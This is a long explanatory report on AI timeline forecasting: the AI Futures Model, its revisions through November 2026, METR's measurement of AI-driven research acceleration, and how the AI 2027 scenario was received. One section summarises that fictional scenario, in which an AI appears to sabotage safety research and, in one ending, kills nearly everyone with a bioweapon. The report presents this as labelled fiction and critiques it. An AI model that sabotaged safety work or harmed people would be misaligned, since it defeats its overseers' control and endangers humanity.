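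The model that replaced it in December 2025 predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the original did when both used Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth. AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to having overestimated AI's help with research. It traced the overestimate to the missing diminishing returns, the interpolation error and an interpolation method that was too optimistic even when it worked as intended. The group said that such improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimated that actual progress as of mid-2026 was roughly 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

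## The AI Futures Model and its revisions, December 2025 to November 2026

For AI 2027, the forecasters calculated separately when a superhuman coder would arrive and what would happen afterwards. The AI Futures Model replaced those calculations in December 2025. It runs a single simulation from the present to superintelligence, so an assumption about computing power, for example, affects every date. Over the next eleven months the group revised its forecasts three times, always toward earlier dates. In November 2026 it concluded that the model had greatly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

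### Three stages

The model produces dates for several milestones. These are the main ones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
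| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage ends with AC. In the original version, the forecaster guessed what time horizon an AC would need, as in the AI 2027 forecast, and extrapolated METR's trend to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon. AC arrives when the leading company reaches that amount. It comes later if companies spend less on chips than expected, and sooner if AIs help researchers improve algorithms.

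The second stage, from AC to SAR, depends on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's initial median estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher, and he later raised this to 4.

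In the third stage, AIs do all the research. Better taste leads to better software, which gives AIs better taste, but good ideas also get harder to find. A ratio, b, shows which effect is stronger when only taste is improving. It is the time AIs take to double their research speedup, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, five doublings take 2.8 years, and any number of them would take less than 3.4. If b is 1.2, five doublings take 7.4 years.

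AI Futures Project reports that with Lifland's settings, b is 1.2 in the median case. It is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7, roughly its value in the AI 2027 model, in 17%. Superintelligence can still come fairly quickly when b is above 1, because the company keeps adding computing power.

Each simulation begins with projections of the leading company's computing power and staff, and with a randomly drawn value for every uncertain parameter. At each step, the program calculates how much of the coding work AIs can do, how many experiments the company can run and how much it learns from them. These determine how much the software improves. Better software and more training computation raise effective compute, which determines what AIs can do at the next step. The program records when each simulation passes each milestone, and many simulations give a distribution over dates. Data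 support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The draws are partly correlated. In runs where AIs learn to code quickly, they also tend to acquire research taste quickly, so when the first stage ends early, the later stages usually go quickly too. The value of b is below 0.7 in 35% of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, twice the share among all simulations.

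### From the model's output to a forecast

Lifland adjusted what the simulations gave him before he called it his forecast:

| Lifland, December 2025 | Model output | All things considered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Less than a year from AC to ASI | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years from AC to ASI | 43% | 60% |

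His final distribution for AC had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, and its 80% range covered more than half a century. He moved the median later mainly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found and for companies possibly running short of good training data. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, and was glad he had when errors were later found in it. For the later stages he adjusted in the other direction, because the AI Futures Model leaves out AIs that speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

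Kokotajlo felt that AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He kept its median and widened the distribution on both sides, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He trusted the model less for what happens after AC than for AC itself. He also tested the most disputed assumption, that time horizons grow superexponentially. When he switched to exponential growth and kept his other settings, AC arrived five years later, in 2034.

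### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thought the model far too sensitive to this assumption. One of its 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, and Kwa found that changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to pin this number down. In February 2026 he proposed a model with eight parameters and no time horizons, which he described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

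dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E))

The symbols are as follows:

- S is the efficiency of AI software and t is time, so dS/dt is how fast the software improves.
- L is human research labor and C is computing power. Kwa entered projections for both.
- f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AIs can do.
- α and ζ measure how much extra labor and extra computing power add to research.
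- β measures how quickly further improvements get harder.
- CS, the product of C and S, is effective compute, and E is the amount at which AIs can do half of the tasks.
- v measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute.
- σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps f between 0 and 1.

In the first equation, L is divided by 1 − f because people move to the tasks that AIs can't do, as in the example for Davidson's model. Research therefore speeds up as f rises. The exponent β makes further growth harder as software improves. At β = 0.65, once software is 100 times as efficient, research has to be 20 times as productive to keep the same percentage growth.

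The second equation implies that the odds of automation, f/(1 − f), are proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. Kwa assumed that AIs could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, the odds are 0.6. For AIs to do 99% of the tasks, the odds must rise 165-fold, to 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, and the middle of that range gives a factor of about two million. He also assumed that software was improving fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, AIs would reach 99% in the second half of 2031, or around the start of 2029 if 1/v is 1.5 and in the spring of 2034 if it is 4.2.

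Unlike this shortcut, the full model has automation speeding up software research, but growth in computing power slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Kwa deliberately made several assumptions that delay automation. In his model, AIs never do all the research, their taste never becomes superhuman, and more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. One simplification speeds automation up by letting extra computing power make up for scarce labor more easily than in the AI Futures Model. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and sharply diminishing returns.

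Kwa's date is close to those of the AI Futures Model, but this is only mildly reassuring because he took his inputs partly from other forecasting models, spent about 15 hours on the work and put little weight on the exact year. He also doubted that anyone could test his model on the past, because AIs automated very little AI research before 2025. The clearer result of his simplified model is that extreme growth does not require superexponential time horizons or superhuman taste.

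### Earlier dates in April 2026

AI Futures Project's first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still used time horizons. In it, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements and tested new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the fast growth in time horizons of 2024 and 2025 had continued. Both men had estimated that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

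Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He based the change on his opinion of how good the model was, and no measurement could show whether one year or three was the right figure.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August the group agreed that this was a serious weakness, as was the disputed shape of the curve. In December Kokotajlo had written that coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, would be the best trend to extrapolate if the data existed. In the August revision, extrapolating coding uplift became the preferred method.

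An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is the uplift minus 1. If it doubles every T months, the wait until AC is

T × log₂((uplift needed for AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20 for AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

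Replacing one of his numbers at a time with another figure that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Months until AC | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

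The forecast depends little on how much uplift AC is assumed to require, which is the main advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons. Even a requirement of 200 would add only 17 months. Present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it conflict. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, while a METR study gave 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

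The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the extra speed from AI doubled about every two months. Part of the jump came from one unusually strong model, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimate of present uplift is too high but the doubling time is still correct. The comparison is also imperfect because the earlier figure was a median among people chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

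The full model uses the forecaster's estimates of today's uplift and its doubling time to set how quickly AIs take over coding tasks as effective compute grows. It then simulates the date of AC rather than extrapolating the uplift directly. Growth in uplift speeds up somewhat near the end because AIs in this model can eventually do every coding task, unlike those in Kwa's.

The group added a third method, which related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines scores from many tests. The leading AI developer's yearly revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company with an AC would earn and calculated when the trend would reach that amount. They expected revenue growth to slow soon to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

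Each forecaster gave weights to the three methods, and the program mixed the results accordingly. After further adjustments by hand, these were the forecasts for AC:

| August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

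Halstead, a co-author publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they use the same model of computing power and research. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

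### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo also had evidence from the AI 2027 scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared changes in various quantities with the scenario's predictions. They found in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, reaching superintelligence about 32 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 49 months, until mid-2029.

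The percentage depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data and a slightly different set of predictions, the group put the pace at 70–90%. It calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace were 75%.

The scenario did best on the technology. It had predicted China's leading AI would be about six months behind the best American one in mid-2026, and the group estimated the real gap at seven months. It did worse on politics and public opinion. The Chinese government did not merge the country's AI projects, as far as the group could tell, and a survey the group used to track public concern about AI showed no increase. AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in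 early 2025.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. On November 5 they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

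The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason.

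Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

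AI Futures Project had to convert this into a number its model also produces, the acceleration due to AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same arithmetic gives 1.2 and 2.6 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Kwa's equations can show why. At his starting rates, better software accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If AI speeds up only software, software has to improve 2.1 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With α at 0.25, a value within Kwa's range, that requires 20 times as much labor.

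Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. Anthropic employees told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. So employees may have become far more productive than the forecasters believed, or labor may matter more than the models assume. AIs may also have been improving the choice of experiments, or METR's estimate may be too high.

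### Filtering the simulations

In the August version of the model, a 1.7-fold acceleration was possible but unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least that much in November 2026. To find out what the evidence implied, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its parameter distributions unchanged, discarded the simulations that did not match the evidence, and looked at the dates in the rest.

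A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 10,000 simulations fall into three groups, and that fast ones are far more likely to show the observed acceleration:

| Type of simulation | Before filtering | Runs that match the evidence | Share after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 6,000 | 30 | 9% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 90 | 28% |
| Fast | 1,000 | 200 | 63% |

Only 320 runs match, or 3.2% of the total. Most of them are fast, so applying Bayes' rule by counting the matching runs raises the fast group's share from 10% to 63%, without changing any assumption about how AI develops.

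In the real model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November gave a median date for SAR of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues then also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. This gave later dates, because many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May and so were accelerating faster than the evidence suggests.

They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

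| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November only | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AIs have automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes the further acceleration from automation itself, and because AIs in its median run match the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A toy model by Davidson also implied a date in 2027, if software can keep improving itself. All these methods depend heavily on data about one company, so their agreement is weak evidence that those data are right.

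Filtering treats the 1.7 as known, but METR's estimate is far from certain. Suppose that before reading the report, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that METR's method is unreliable, and that an unreliable method would produce a figure like 1.7 20% of the time whatever the truth. In the example, a reliable method would produce it only 3.2% of the time. The chance that the method is unreliable then rises to 61%, and the fast group's share is 30% instead of 63%. A result that a forecaster considered very unlikely is partly a reason to doubt the measurement, though less so for someone who had other evidence of acceleration or who never trusted the model's 4%.

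Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that the model was wrong. They considered errors in its parameter values and in its equations, and thought one of the most likely problems was how it handles coding when AIs are close to AC. They also inferred that each extra ECI point had recently been raising AI's contribution to research by a growing factor. They called the analysis highly preliminary and did not settle on an explanation. Until they do, the February date comes from the few runs of a faulty model that happened to match one observation, possibly for the wrong reasons.

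The forecasters' final views were less extreme than the filtered result. All of them expected SAR to arrive at some point in 2027, and their chances of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Since December 2025 their medians had moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
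| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

SAR is a harder milestone than AC, so the last revision was larger than the years alone suggest. In December Lifland had added a year and a half to the model's median for AC to allow for unknown mistakes that would have made its dates too early. METR's evidence points instead to a mistake that made them too late.

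### Disagreement about 2027

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if it had not arrived by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. The measurements are noisy, and small differences in how fast growth accelerates can move the date a lot, so he thought a plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

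Mowshowitz also thought the report should not have surprised people so much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and that AI companies had long been describing rapid internal progress. Anyone who had already believed the companies needed to revise their views only slightly in November.

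Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, used data on how OpenAI's staff use AI at work, and found that the length of real tasks AIs completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam attributed the gap to benchmark tasks being tidier than real work, a problem that also affects METR's estimate for Anthropic. But Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the two companies may really have differed.

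The group's dates all assume no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters had been inconsistent about this until August, when they decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that condition, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay it past 2027, should put the overall chance of a 2027 arrival at 42%. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for such a slowdown. If they succeed and 2027 passes without an SAR, that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

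## How the models were explained to the public, 2025–2026

AI Futures Project presented its forecasts to the public as a story, *AI 2027*, and later through an adjustable website, aifuturesmodel.com. A story can show how one event might lead to another, but not how likely the whole sequence is. On the website, people can see how far a date moves when they change an assumption, though they need to understand what the assumption means. Newspapers often reduced both to a date, which is easier to remember but leaves out the reasoning and the uncertainty.

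### A story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AIs come close to fully automating coding, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. China has stolen a copy of the company's AI and is only a few months behind when OpenBrain's staff notice that the newest system seems to be sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people survive.

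The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending. Lifland told AXRP that with only one ending, readers might have thought the team was more confident than it was. The team also wanted to work out what success would require. They tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find a version that seemed politically realistic. The slowdown ending therefore depends partly on luck, because the company's new design happens to work even though there is little time to test it.

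The two endings convey uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date, because the story splits only after the rapid progress of 2027 is well under way. Lifland considered much slower progress plausible. When he gave the interview, his median for the time from AC to superintelligence was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten, compared with about one year in the story.

Some of the story's most memorable details were less likely than readers might assume. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, and said many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. He remembered putting the chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

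### Why they chose a story

The authors knew that any detailed future is unlikely to happen exactly as described, and readers probably tend to overlook this because of the conjunction fallacy. They still preferred a story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing out each step made them notice questions they had missed, much as military planners learn from acting out a war over Taiwan. Specific predictions also let people check later who had been right. Lifland added that people are more likely to finish a story than an abstract argument, and that a story makes the danger feel more real.

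Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, praises that forecast but lists errors, such as a wave of AI propaganda that had not appeared. One good forecast is weak evidence for the method, because people remember the scenarios that came true and forget the rest.

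Stories are also too tame. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month, although it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such surprises. Including more would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

The story was not taken directly from the timelines model either. The team finished most of its computing power forecasts early and used them in the story, but it made the timelines forecast later, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

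### Fiction presented as a forecast

The story got far more attention than Lifland had expected. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its readers included Vice President JD Vance.

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of today's AI, welcomed the attempt to make people take the risks seriously, but he thought the graphs and citations made a thriller look like research. He noted that the forecasters' own ranges, in an appendix, ran past 2050, but that the main text never conveyed this uncertainty. His criticism is largely fair, because readers could finish the story without seeing those ranges.

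His calculation is less convincing. He supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and got a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous, but it was only an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 50% each, the result is 0.4%, and at 80% it is 17%. The developments are also not independent, since an AI that is good at research makes the next advance more likely. More importantly, his method gives the chance that everything happens as written, which the authors never claimed was likely. Readers deciding whether to worry need the chance of any similarly drastic outcome, and many other sequences of events could lead to one.

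Marcus also expected AI agents that help with research to remain little more than demonstrations for years. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 are evidence against this.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of claims about AI, was harsher, calling the story fan fiction disguised as science or serious policy advice. It saw the polished web page as a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. But AI 2027 was labeled a scenario, stated that it aimed for accuracy and made no recommendations, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Several competing scenarios would have helped offset the vividness of a single one, but Lifland found the submissions disappointing.

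Other critics objected to false precision in the model behind the story. Lifland accepted several of titotal's technical corrections but thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The two positions are compatible, because a model can help organize an argument even when its dates deserve little trust.

### What "2027" meant

When the AI 2027 team began writing, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the earlier year because he still considered it the most likely one and, according to the launch post, because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", presents the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

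On November 22, 2025, the authors added a note to the opening page of *AI 2027*. They wrote that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Lifland thought many people had correctly concluded that AGI could come soon, but he had not expected so much attention to the exact year. He considered the title partly responsible, since it gave the year without any of this uncertainty.

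### The website and its default settings

In December 2025 the group invited readers to try its new model on aifuturesmodel.com. Users can adjust the most important inputs with sliders and switch off some features to simplify the model. Since August 2026 they have also been able to choose between methods of forecasting AC. Someone who doubts that time horizons will grow superexponentially can change that assumption and see how much later the model predicts AC will arrive.

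A slider makes every setting equally easy to choose, and visitors who don't know what research taste means can't tell a reasonable value from an absurd one. Epoch AI warns users of its adjustable model, GATE, that the results depend on the assumptions they enter. It recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers the specific numbers much less reliable.

The site's default settings were at first Lifland's, because he was the first author. A label beside the graphs identified the settings as his, but journalists attributed the dates to the better-known Kokotajlo. In January 2026 the group made Kokotajlo's settings the default to reduce the confusion.

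A second, less obvious problem with the opening display was that it showed the result of setting every input to its median, which can differ from the median result of many simulations. Suppose a technology must pass through two independent stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. If both stages take their median time, the total is four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take seven years or more, so the median total is seven years.

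The same example shows that subtracting one median date from another does not give the median time between them. The median date for finishing the first stage is two years away and the median for finishing both is seven years away, but the second stage has a median length of two years, not five. Similarly, Lifland's median dates for AC and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

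### The "delayed" doom timeline

In January 2026, several newspapers reported the new model as a delay to disaster. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end.

Both the old model and the new one forecast what AIs would be able to do, and the new one went no further than superintelligence. Neither calculated a date for human extinction. The killing of humanity in 2030 came from one ending of the story, and the headlines combined it with a change in the model's dates.

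The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* noted that the new model gave no date for AI domination and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that his group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication. But it described a delay of about three years while moving superintelligence from 2027 to 2034, a difference of seven years. The smaller figure may have come from the group's announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had. The Independent also quoted Marcus as calling the story's narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", although he had used those words about one step in it, the development of an AI called Agent-3.

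AI Futures Project replied later that month with a clarification. It objected that some articles had implied it was once confident about 2027, and that several had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings, which were Lifland's and not Kokotajlo's. The size of the delay depends heavily on which dates are compared:

| What is compared | Before | After | Apparent delay |
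| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| The Independent's dates for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The first three rows compare equivalent figures. The medians follow the group's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year. The group wrote to each publication's general contact address. It reported in a comment under the clarification that only one had replied, denying any error.

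Marcus also treated the later dates as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during President Trump's second term, and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it would probably not arrive this decade. The last claim was roughly right, since Kokotajlo's median was then around 2030, but that median left a substantial chance of an earlier date. Lifland believed Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

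The group moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November it announced in a headline that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen "in 2027 After All". That post, by Lifland and colleagues, is more careful in its opening paragraphs, which give probabilities and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different events.

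The group's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The year in that title is part of a plan, unlike the year in *AI 2027*, which was a prediction.

### How people respond to dates and words

All sides in these disputes assumed that the date matters to the public. In March 2024, the researchers Menon and Zhang tested a version of that assumption in a survey experiment, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. They randomly divided Americans into four groups. Three read a short text in which experts predicted that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. People told that the AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant year.

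This suggests that moving a headline date by a few years may do little to change how worried people are. But the experiment was about jobs rather than extinction, and finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. Each group saw only a single year, so the experiment can't show whether people understand a range or the difference between a median and a most likely year. It also didn't test *AI 2027* or the website, which did not exist yet. The evidence on how readers understood those two comes from press coverage and feedback to the authors, not from controlled tests. It shows that some people misread the forecasts, but not how many or whether a different presentation would have helped.

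Replacing numbers with words can also cause misunderstanding. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent of the CIA had meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stands for a stated range of probabilities, and a commenter on the January clarification recommended the same solution. Readers could see from Kokotajlo's own summary in November 2025, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", that he was unsure, but not whether an arrival in 2027 or in 2050 would surprise him.

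### What to give readers beside a date

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for AC, from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, would have made the headline "AI to automate coding by 2030". A version that avoids the main misunderstandings needs only a few sentences:

Assuming AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible, Lifland gives a 50% chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. He gives a 10% chance that this happens by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it hasn't happened by October 2070. His forecast depends heavily on his estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers today and how quickly that speedup is growing.

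The description of the company's choice matters because "automate coding" could mean anything from writing most of the code to replacing every programmer. Readers learn from the opening condition that the forecast does not allow for a deliberate slowdown. The range shows that 2027 and 2060 are both compatible with Lifland's beliefs. The last sentence identifies the estimates most likely to change the forecast.

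## What later forecasts and risk assessments took from the models, 2022–2026

People can cite a forecasting model, reuse its structure with their own numbers, or change a probability or a decision because of it. A footnote proves citation. Shared equations or code prove reuse, but a similar structure does not, since two people can have the same idea. Showing that a model changed someone's probability requires estimates from before and after, and some reason to think that nothing else caused the change. Decisions are hardest to trace, because officials and executives rarely explain what persuaded them and may cite a forecast that supports what they already wanted to do.

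Two articles from 2026 cite the AI Futures Project, but only one uses its model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* credits the project with good work on how the United States might slow AI development, but its results don't depend on that work. It relies on Epoch AI for the finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, for the estimate that America's advantage in chips should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a new rule to the AI Futures Project's model and ran it, so their result depends entirely on that model.

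### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. They forecast various catastrophes, first alone and then in teams, and tried to change each other's minds. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these medians for AI:

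| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

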